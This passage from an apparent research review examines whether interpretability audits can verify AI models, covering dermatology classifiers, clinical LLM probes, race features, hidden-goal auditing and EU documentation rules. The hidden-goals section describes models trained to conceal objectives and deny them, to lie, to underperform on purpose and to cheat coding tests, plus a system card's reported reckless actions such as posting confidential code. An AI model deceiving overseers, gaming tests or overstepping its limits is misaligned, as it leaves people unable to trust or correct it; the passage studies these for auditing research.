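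These scores describe only what a neuron responds to. To measure its role in a decision, Dreyer and colleagues use concept relevance propagation, which works backwards layer by layer, dividing the model's score for a class among the components that contributed to it. A neuron's relevance is its largest share on any test image, so a neuron that contributed heavily to one image can rank above one that contributed moderately to all of them. Ideally, every relevant neuron would have a positive valid score and a negative spurious one. However, concept relevance propagation only divides up the model's score and doesn't test what happens when a neuron is changed.

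### What happened to the ABCDE rule

Dermatologists teach the warning signs of melanoma as Asymmetry, Border, Colour, Diameter and Evolving. Dreyer and colleagues translated each into a list of phrases, including these:

| Sign | Phrases |
|---|---|
| Asymmetry | "asymmetric lesion", "atypical pigment network" |
| Border | "ragged border", "notched border" |
| Colour | "multicolored", "blue-white veil" |
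| Diameter | "large lesion", "larger than 6mm" |
| Evolving | "changing", "growing", "bleeding", "crusty surface" |

The phrases for asymmetry, border and colour describe features that a single photograph can show. Diameter is harder to judge, because a small mole photographed at high magnification can fill the frame, and cropping removes still more of the context. A neuron that matches "large lesion" may respond to lesions that take up much of the picture, which isn't what dermatologists mean by a diameter above 6 millimetres. Size is also a matter of degree, like texture and shape, which *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) says need a continuous scale and not just a test for presence or absence.

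A ruler in the photograph would provide the missing scale, but "ruler" is on the spurious list. Its inclusion is reasonable, because doctors may be more likely to measure moles that worry them, and a model could learn to treat any ruler as a bad sign. But a model that read the ruler correctly would be following the rule, and the neuron's similarity to the word "ruler" can't show which way the model is using it.

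"Evolving" means a mole has changed over weeks or months, which one photograph can't show. Bleeding or a crust may come from a recent change, but a lesion can also stay crusty for years. The phrases also don't clearly belong to melanoma. The list for other conditions includes "scabbed" and "white scales", which are close to "crusty" and "scaly" on the melanoma list, and "crystalline structures" is on both lists. If a phrase counts for both diagnoses, the auditor can't tell which direction would be wrong.

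The translation therefore lacks content validity for two of the five letters. An auditor could supply the missing information by giving the model a measured diameter and an earlier photograph. If the model sees only one unscaled image, an honest auditor would report that it can't follow those two parts of the rule, regardless of what its neurons appear to represent.

### Removing the neurons that the audit named

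The audit found neurons that matched "blue-white veil" and "irregular streaks", both relevant to melanoma, and "regular border", relevant to harmless moles. It also found neurons for red skin, blue plasters and rulers. Those for red skin and plasters contributed strongly to "other", and those for rulers contributed slightly more to melanoma. The test set contained no melanoma images with red skin or plasters, so classifying every image with either feature as "other" would have caused no errors on that set.

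Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. In one, they removed 40 neurons they had labelled as spurious from the 512 in the layer just before the output. In the other, they used the same neurons to find and delete training images with plasters, rulers or red skin, then retrained the model while pasting such objects onto other images at random. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean images, where accuracy on melanoma rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

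They then added the artefacts to clean test images. For red skin, they mixed 70% of each pixel's original colour with 30% of a pinkish red. Accuracy on non-melanoma images fell by over 20% even after they had removed the 40 neurons. Only retraining greatly reduced the model's sensitivity to the artefacts.

The red-skin neurons probably didn't cause these errors. According to the audit, red skin counted towards "other", so a red tint should have pushed harmless moles further towards the right answer. But the tint also changes the mole's colour and reduces contrast, which could affect neurons that the audit had approved under "Colour". If so, part of the drop comes from neurons for a legitimate criterion responding to a distorted picture, and removing spurious neurons could not have prevented that part.

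Naming some of the responsible components doesn't show that the others are harmless. SemanticLens has no completeness guarantee like the one for Datta and colleagues' proxy search, because a concept can be spread over neurons whose top images look like something else. An auditor should therefore treat a witness as a hypothesis, remove it, and test the model on images where the problem would appear, since the removal looked successful on the clean images alone.

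The audit was still useful, because Dreyer and colleagues used the labelled neurons to find the training images that caused the problem. But retraining produces a new network, in which the old labels may no longer apply, so the auditor has to start again.

### The 53-point gap

Language models that review medical messages raise a similar problem. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on 400 cases. Physicians had judged 144 of them to contain a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and the other 256 to be harmless. The model's written answers flagged 65 of the hazards (45.1%), but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract the first figure from the second and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge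 and its actions.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure to argue that evidence about a model's internals shouldn't by itself decide whether anyone may deploy it. That conclusion may well be right, but the figure exaggerates the gap.

The AUC measures how well the probe ranks cases, while 45.1% is the share of hazards caught at one threshold. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of cases correctly and the model's answers were correct for 70%, a gap of 26 points.

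The scoring method also made the model look worse. A program searched the answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice addressed to a care coordinator, such as contacting the patient's provider. When a better program scored the answers, the model caught 72.9% of hazards, which reduces Basu and colleagues' own gap to 25 points. Also, 21 of the hazards concerned privacy, and a sensible answer to a privacy problem need not mention a doctor or an ambulance.

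The probe had an advantage too, because the cases came from two sources:

| Source | Hazard | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages about Medicaid patients | 12 | 188 |

Labeling every physician-written case a hazard and every real message harmless would be right 80% of the time without any medical judgment, which is better than the model's original score. The probe was more accurate than that, so it must have also detected something else, but much of its accuracy could have come from writing style. Its AUC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer, before the model had done most of its processing, which suggests that much of the information was in surface features of the text. A probe trained and tested only on physician-written cases would be more convincing.

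The probe also learned from the physicians' labels, which the model was not given. The activations may contain a patient's symptoms and medicines without the model having combined them into a judgement that the patient is in danger. Either way, an auditor whose internal criterion required only an accurate hazard probe would pass this model, even though the model's answers missed 39 of 144 hazards under the more generous scoring.

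### Trying to turn detection into action

Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the missed hazards by changing activations. Some tests used Steerling-8B, a model that passes information through a layer of labelled medical concepts, and the rest used Qwen. The table gives the best result for each method, together with random concepts for comparison:

| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
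|---|---|---|
| Setting hazard concepts to zero (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Setting random concepts to zero (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising 20 hazard-related autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 22 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 23 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The labelled concepts did no better than random ones. The autoencoder had 3,695 features that differed between hazards and harmless cases, but raising the 20 strongest changed nothing. Raising random features changed nothing either, so the intervention may have been too weak, and the result isn't good evidence that the model ignores those 20 features. The autoencoder was also poor by current standards. It was trained on only about 63,000 tokens and used an average of 1,455 features per token, which is not very sparse.

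Each correction direction was the difference between Qwen's mean activations on hazards it had caught and on hazards it had missed. At layer 23, the strongest correction fixed 24% of the misses. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time to test a random direction at that strength, but at half the strength a random direction did more harm than good. These figures cover only hazards, so they don't show how many harmless messages the altered model would flag. A direction that made the model flag more messages of every kind would also score well.

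### The answer format and the place to look

Where an auditor looks can change the result. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave three open models 60 patient descriptions and asked how urgently each patient needed care. The models answered either in their own words or by choosing one of four letters. Only the instructions after the description differed between the two versions.

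While the models read the description, their medical features were active in both versions, and a probe identified which patients needed emergency care with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00. Those features were inactive at the token where a model had to produce a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues calculated how much each active feature directly raised or lowered the score for each letter. In the two Gemma models, features that responded most to the answer options and instructions accounted for over 91% of the total, and the medical features accounted for none of it.

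An auditor who looked at the description would conclude that the models represent the patient's condition, while one who looked at the final token might wrongly conclude that they ignore it. The larger Gemma model chose an acceptable letter for 81.7% of the patients, far more than guessing would achieve, so information about the patient must have reached the answer. It could have travelled through other features, or through earlier steps that a calculation of direct effects leaves out. The study also tracked only three broadly medical features per layer, which may not be the ones that represent urgency.

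Free answers were 16.7 points more accurate than letters for the smaller Gemma model but 10 points less accurate for the larger one. A hospital should therefore audit a model in the answer format its staff will use.

Stronger models also sometimes fail to act on a correct observation. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested them on cancer care and counted answers in which the written reasoning named the right next step but the final decision didn't follow it. The share ranged from 3.1% to 9.1% across models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest share, but mainly because it committed to an action more readily, often the wrong one. These percentages come from the models' text, so they aren't directly comparable with a gap measured by a probe.

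### Race in clinical models

Race is an obvious thing to test for an auditor who applies the strict reading. When Basu and colleagues added racial descriptions to the physician-written cases, Steerling-8B caught 48% of hazards for Black patients, 45% for white patients and 37% for Hispanic patients. The difference in overall accuracy wasn't statistically significant, although hundreds of the model's medical concepts responded differently by race. As with the mortgage model, these internal differences don't establish that the model's decisions differ by race.

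Some demographic information is easy to locate inside a model. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, asked OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, to invent patients with particular illnesses. It made 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients female, compared with about 76% of real US patients. They took the activation for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male", doubled it, and wrote it into one layer at the last token of the illness's name. Every invented patient was then male, and the text remained fluent. Information about race was more spread out. Changing one layer had less effect than it did for gender, and changing several neighbouring layers together worked better.

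Race can also enter a medical record indirectly. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) used sentences from real clinical notes. Some named the patient's race, while others mentioned only a language or country of origin, such as a need for a Spanish interpreter. In three open models, the indirect mentions led to different associations from the direct ones. For Black patients, for example, the indirect mentions led to associations with Haiti and the Caribbean. An auditor who built a race detector only from sentences like "42-year-old African American woman" might therefore miss much of what a model infers. Hu and colleagues also reversed and amplified the activations of the neurons they had found, which changed some biased predictions but left substantial effects in place.

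In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) give the clearest evidence that such a feature can matter. They searched two Gemma 2 models for the autoencoder feature that best predicted whether a hospital discharge note described a Black or a white patient. Only 4.3% of the notes stated the patient's race. The best feature responded to "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

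Ahsan and Wallace then strengthened this feature while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations for their answers mentioned race.

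The size of the effect is hard to interpret for two reasons. Ahsan and Wallace chose the strength of the change partly because it produced many "yes" answers in a trial run. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration, so strengthening it may have suggested violence directly as well as through race. The experiment shows that the feature can change the models' judgement, but not how often it does so with unaltered notes.

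They looked for ordinary reliance on race by giving the models pairs of notes that differed only in the patient's stated race. The models had to look for evidence of particular conditions, such as uterine fibroids, or decide whether a patient should get pain relief. Race changed the balance between "yes" and "no" in all five combinations of model and task. Setting seven to nine race-related features to zero left the racial difference unchanged in three combinations and reduced it only slightly in the other two. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced it in four. In a simpler task, where the models invented patients, removing a single feature had worked better than instructions. Removing the feature cut the share of Black patients among invented cocaine users from 88% to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes cut it to 64%.

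An auditor who tested only the labelled race features on the realistic tasks would have found almost no effect and might have passed models that still treated the two notes differently. Changing the race in the text exposed the difference. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex cases race may be entangled with clinical concepts. If a model's representation of drug use also carries information about race, removing it would damage a criterion doctors need, but keeping it would let race influence the decision. Such a representation is both clinical and non-clinical, while the strict requirement assumes that an auditor can assign everything the model uses to one category or the other.

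## The requirement to have no hidden goals

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained a language model to promote Bird Labs, a fictional cloud-computing company. When the model's instructions identify the user as a business customer, it steers customers who ask about renting processors towards Bird Labs. If the customer asks whether it has a hidden goal, its answer is no. With users on a free plan, it behaves like the original model.

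An auditor who knew about Bird Labs could test for its influence using the same method as for insurance status in the triage example. But a general ban on hidden goals gives the auditor no specific concept to test for, so the auditor first has to decide what a goal would look like inside a network, and then show that the model has none.

### What counts as a goal

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief or a desire to the extent that assuming so helps to predict what it does. Beliefs, desires and actions constrain one another, so someone who knows two of them can often guess the third. An animal probably wants food, safety or a mate, so an observer can work out what it believes from its actions. Nobody knows what a language model wants, if anything, and its apparent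 beliefs change with the prompt. In an ordinary conversation, its only actions are what it says. Many combinations of beliefs and desires would therefore fit the same transcript.

A goal in this sense is a pattern in behaviour, and it may have no feature or circuit of its own. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may have no component that represents discovered attacks, because each one results from a general search through possible moves. In that case, an auditor who looked inside for a "discovered attack" feature would not find one, even though the program often plays discovered attacks.

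Conversely, some behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a goal is only a habit. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden. It might be trying to mislead its owner, or it might have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, habit is the more likely explanation. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

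### Four substitutes

Auditors therefore test something more specific than "no hidden goals":

| Substitute | What the auditor measures | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Named goals | Whether the model pursues any goal on a list | Goals that nobody listed |
| Signs of deception | Whether the activations suggest lying or concealment | Goals that the model isn't aware of |
| Stated and inferred objectives | Whether the model's account of its aims matches its decisions | Decisions that the test didn't cover |
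| Planted goals | How often auditors find goals that researchers trained into models | Goals unlike the planted ones |

Looking for signs of deception doesn't require naming the goal, but it works only if the model represents its denial as false. Cooney, Africa and Irving think that even an honest model could probably have a bad goal without being aware enough of it to report it (*Did you lie?*, 2026).

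*Pando* (2026) studies how to compare a model's stated objectives with its inferred ones. An AI agent sees ten questions with a model's answers, sometimes with output from tools that inspect the model's internals, and has to predict the model's decisions in new cases. Some of the models explain their decisions faithfully, while others give misleading explanations or none. When the explanations were faithful, questioning the model worked at least as well as every internal method. The internal tools helped only when they isolated the features relevant to the decision. The result for faithful explanations is of little use for finding hidden goals, since a model that explained itself faithfully would already have revealed its goal.

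Planting hidden goals tests the auditors, not the model they will audit. The other approaches still need these tests, because nobody can measure how often a method fails without cases where the answer is known.

### Four teams and one planted objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective and hide it, then asked four teams to find the objective. It was to do whatever the reward model scored highly. A reward model is a separate network that scores a language model's answers during training, and it only approximates what people want. For example, if a reward model gave recipes extra points for chocolate, a language model with this objective would add chocolate whether or not the user wanted it.

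*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden goal. Sparse autoencoders were among the techniques that helped, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that teams with interpretability tools did materially better than a team without access to data. That comparison can't show how much the tools contributed, because the teams also differed in their access to data.

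The exercise shows that people can sometimes find a concealed objective that nobody has described to them. But it used only one model, so it can't show how often they would miss such an objective or report one that isn't there. Human teams also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so later researchers have used AI agents as auditors.

### Fifty-six models and one AI auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some are close to what people mean by a hidden goal, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. Others are more like habits, such as becoming peppier as a conversation goes on. They taught each behaviour to some models through example conversations and to others through invented documents that described the model as having it. They then trained the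 models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger form of training, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with a model and, in most set-ups, use one other tool. At the end it had to name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any matched the planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

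With chat alone it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all worked from outside the model, and each used a second AI model to write large batches of varied prompts:

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
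| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Among models with the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those that had learned from documents, but left it at about 34% for those that had learned from conversations. Among models with the stronger training, the tools reduced success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

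The two most useful internal tools were activation oracles and a method that pushed the model's activations in the direction they take when an auditor starts a confession for the model. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they did help the agent identify one model's opposition to AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. On the same model, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with the best outside tools.

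The agent also didn't always follow up when a tool pointed to the right subject. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Pushing models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may use the tools better.

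These success rates are an incomplete measure of an audit, because all 56 models had something to find and an agent that must name ten behaviours will name ten for a harmless model too. To find out whether a new model had any hidden goal, a developer would need a different test, in which the auditor could also answer "none".

### Probes for lying

An auditor can ask a model whether it has a hidden goal and use a probe to check whether the model believes its answer. Building the probe doesn't require knowing what the goal is, but the auditor still needs to ask a question that touches on it.

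As with activation oracles, a probe can have a high AUC but perform poorly at the chosen threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements on records of AI agents at work. The probe had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive records when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it flagged 1%. An earlier probe result also depended heavily on the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and the figure fell to 73.2% once they corrected it.

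Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, also compared models that had been told to lie with models trained to lie. They built 13 of the trained kind, which discuss a hidden behaviour in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One, for example, is convinced that the user is female but claims not to know. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing would score 0.5:

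| Detector | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on answers to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to confirm that the models held the hidden beliefs.

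Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results four months later. They collected 163,016 conversations, half of them containing a false statement that the model should be able to identify as false, usually because something earlier in the conversation contradicts it. One of their probes is a small transformer that takes in six layers and many tokens together. They tested it on the Bird Labs model and seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had built. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with beliefs about the user's gender. For the eighth, which was trained to underperform in maths, it was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the underperformance, perhaps because the model could not identify its own habit without one.

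More data and a larger probe probably explain some of the improvement over the earlier results, but the test was also easier because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged and the honest denials that it had not. A much simpler method, which compared the probabilities of the model's two possible answers to a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", had a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. For these denials, the activations added little to what an auditor could learn from the model's output probabilities.

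The probe caught 94% of the Bird Labs model's false denials to business customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-plan version of the model may "believe" it has no such goal. Auditors who tested the model only as free users would probably have reported no hidden goal.

Auditors can improve a probe by matching it to the type of deception they expect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed 2,000 probes and found that choosing the best single one raised the average AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best one for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. But auditors have to know the type in advance, and a ban on hidden goals doesn't specify which type to expect.

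### Honest and deceptive test cases

All these accuracy figures depend on the researchers having labelled the test cases correctly. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has enough clear cases of strategic deception or honesty.

Role play is one reason it can be hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. A prompt from the MASK benchmark, which measures honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer read like a novel, describing its posture and steady voice before assuring the president that all the documents were safe. MASK would count this as dishonest, but a model that thinks it is writing fiction isn't trying to mislead anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A probe trained on these cases might learn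 to detect fiction instead of deception.

A prompt can also change what a model seems to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. In contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the character in a MASK prompt. So when Gemini says that it is Qwen, it may be mistaken rather than lying. In that case, a probe that did not flag the statement as a lie would be correct.

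After a belief has been trained into a model, someone still has to check that the model holds it. Cooney and colleagues checked with tasks that depended on the belief without mentioning it. One asked for a French translation of a sentence containing "I was very pleased", where the ending of the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. Across such tasks, models built on the newer of two Qwen versions acted on the gender they had been taught 78% of the time, and those built on the older version did so 60% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the models held the belief and had not just been trained to deny it.

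However, checking that a model holds a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies they can detect in some other way, a circularity that Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. The tests therefore probably leave out the lies that are hardest to detect, which would make detectors look better than they are. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors work on real strategic deception, not that detectors will fail on it.

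### Internal checks in system cards

Some developers now run internal checks on models before release and describe them in system cards, the reports published alongside new models. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a wide-ranging alignment assessment. *Section 4a* (2026), an outside writer's summary of that assessment, lists several reckless actions by the model. In one case it posted confidential code publicly, and in another it was asked to stop one person's evaluation but stopped everyone's. Features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during these episodes. Yet Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal.

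A model with a hidden goal would probably show the same internal signs. Anthropic could tell from them that something was wrong, but had to make a further judgement about the episodes to decide what the model was trying to achieve. In the later Claude Mythos 5 card, Anthropic similarly says that the model sometimes acts destructively to serve users' goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive.

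In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. No finding about the model's internal mechanisms contributed to the change.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose an auditor has practised on models with 14 planted goals and missed 3. The auditor also raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless models, and before the audit there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden goal. The chance that remains after a clean audit is

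(0.10 × 3/14) / (0.10 × 3/14 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 2.6%

Counting models gives the same answer. Of 1,400 models, 140 have a hidden goal and 1,260 don't. The audit misses 30 of the 140 and passes 1,134 of the 1,260. That makes 1,164 clean results, of which 30 are wrong. The audit flags the other 236 models, but only 110 of them, or 47%, have a hidden goal, so a flagged model needs further investigation before anyone concludes that it has one.

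Changing one figure at a time shows how much the answer depends on each:

| Change | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| The chance before the audit is 50% | 19.2% |
| The auditor misses 7 of 14 | 5.8% |
| The auditor misses 12 of 14 | 9.6% |

Fourteen planted goals are also too few to measure the miss rate precisely. With 3 misses out of 14, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 5% to 51%, which puts the remaining chance of a hidden goal anywhere from 0.6% to 5.9%.

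Cooney and colleagues give an example of a claim that a safety argument might need: there is at least a 95% probability that a model doesn't believe it has a particular goal. The invented audit's result of 97.4% is above that threshold, but it depends on the auditor having been 90% confident before starting. From a starting point of 50%, the same clean audit would give only 80.8%. No one has a good way to measure the starting probability for a new kind of model.

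The false-alarm rate is also hard to measure, because doing so requires models known to have no hidden goals. A model with nothing planted in it isn't necessarily harmless. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their base model had quirks of its own, which an auditor might reasonably report.

### Whether real goals resemble planted ones

The calculation assumes that an auditor would miss real hidden goals as often as planted ones. Szablewski and colleagues tested part of this assumption by planting the same habit in several ways. They used small models, of about a billion parameters, and three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in any military discussion. For each habit, they adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often.

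Most planted goals come from a short burst of extra training on a finished model. For comparison, Szablewski and colleagues worked the habits into the data for one of the original training stages, which is closer to how an unwanted goal might develop by accident. They also made "student" models that learned a habit only from another model's answers. An agent using activation oracles then tried to identify each habit:

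| How the model acquired the habit | Average success |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Habit worked into an original training stage | 10.8% |
| Learned from another model's answers | 16.3% |

The strongest results generally came from comparing a model with a version that lacked the habit, but the auditor of a new frontier model may not have such a version. Sparse autoencoders gave little valid signal in this study.

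If real goals were as hard to find as the habits in the second row, the invented audit would miss 89.2% of them, and a clean result would lower the chance of a hidden goal only from 10% to 9.9%. This calculation is pessimistic because it relies on one tool, very small models and trivial habits, whereas a real audit would combine several methods. Changes that seemed more realistic also didn't always make habits harder to find. For example, mixing unrelated material into the training data sometimes lowered the success rate and sometimes raised it.

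Real goals could also be easier to find in some ways. Cooney and colleagues point out that the most dangerous kind might require a model to represent its goal across many situations to follow a coherent plan. An auditor would then have many chances to detect it, whereas a fondness for submarines appears only when the conversation turns to war. Researchers have no confirmed example of a highly capable model with such a goal, so they can't tell which effect is stronger.

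### Claiming that a goal is absent

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't verify that a model has no hidden objectives, and that interpretability isn't mature enough to do so by itself. They still want outside evaluators to get the access needed to probe a model, intervene on it, and compare it before and after training. Cooney and colleagues consider high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs "well out of reach", but think lie detectors could still be useful alongside other tools.

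The best evidence for optimism comes from monitoring. Hollinsworth and colleagues used their probes to detect AI agents secretly working on a second task. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the largest amount tried, and generally worked better on larger models. After the secret task began, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the agent's steps than a language model reading the agent's actions did, at a 1% false-alarm rate. However, a monitor only has to catch misbehaviour when it happens, while an audit before release has to rule out goals that may not be active during the test. Hollinsworth and colleagues say such audits have to wait for a better understanding of the personas a model can adopt.

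An auditor could honestly report that a team using these tools found 11 of 14 planted goals in models trained in these ways, and found none in the new model. That is useful evidence for a decision about release, but it doesn't establish that the model has no hidden goals. The auditor can say more about a goal that somebody has named. For Bird Labs, the auditor would ask the model about renting processors as both kinds of customer, then remove the representation of the company from the model's activations and check that the recommendations stay the same.

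## Whether two auditors would reach the same verdict

An auditor has to choose which layers to examine, what to put in place of a removed activation, and how large an effect has to be to count. Two competent auditors might choose differently and reach different verdicts on the same model. If they do, a regulator has little reason to rely on either verdict. This matters in the EU, where companies will soon have to file written accounts of how their AI systems work.

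### What companies must write down in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as tools for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, including drawing up technical documentation. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, this documentation must demonstrate that the system complies and give authorities the information they need to assess it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

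The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the provider to describe in its documentation "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", what the system optimises for, and the relevance of its parameters. The provider must also assess the technical measures that help the organisation using the system to interpret its outputs, and include signed test reports.

The list doesn't mention activations or circuits, so a provider could probably satisfy it by describing the network's design, training data and objective. But such a description doesn't explain why a neural network ranks one patient above another, so a provider that wanted to give a fuller account might turn to mechanistic interpretability.

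*Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives people a separate right to have some decisions explained. It applies when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

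The 2026 amendment postponed the documentation duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation. That right appears to be in force already, because the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, according to a law firm's guide, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply only from the later dates, so it is unclear how useful the right is until then.

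### One model, one tool and 15,840 analyses

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether evidence from circuits would be stable enough for such a filing. The test used GPT-2 small, which has 156 components and 32,491 connections. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with the right name, Anna. Researchers have studied this task in GPT-2 small for years, and existing software can rank the connections by how much they seem to contribute and keep the top ones as the circuit.

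An analyst who uses this software has seven choices to make. Mahale took every option from a published implementation, so that a competent analyst could defend each one. The last column gives the share of pairs of analyses that would still lead to different written statements if every analyst made that choice in the same way:

| Choice | Options | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| How to score a circuit's performance | 4 | 59.4% |
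| What to put in place of a removed connection's signal | 7 | 70.1% |
| Which quantity to rank connections by | 7 | 70.2% |
| How high a circuit must score | 3 | 70.7% |
| Which altered prompts supply the replacement signals | 4 | 70.9% |
| Which wording of the prompts to use | 2 | 72.3% |
| Which random sample of prompts to use | 5 | 73.1% |

Two of the seven ways of replacing a signal don't use altered prompts, so there are 18,480 combinations. The software crashed every time it used one of the seven ranking quantities, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 each produced a circuit that met the required score, and the other 8,279 produced none.

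A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement for the technical documentation. Mahale published the program and committed to it before running the analyses. A language model could have written the statements, but it would have added variation of its own. The main version of the statement describes which layers the circuit mostly occupies and how many components it involves:

| | Few components | Moderate number | Many components |
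|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

For the same model doing the same task, the most common statement is that many components in the early layers produce the behaviour, and the second most common is that a few components in the late layers produce it.

If *n*(*c*) of *N* analyses lead to statement *c*, the share of pairs that disagree is

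1 − [sum over *c* of *n*(*c*) (*n*(*c*) − 1)] / [*N* (*N* − 1)]

If six of ten auditors file one statement and the other four file another, 24 of the 45 possible pairs of auditors disagree, or 53%. Among Mahale's 7,561 statements, 73.2% of pairs disagreed.

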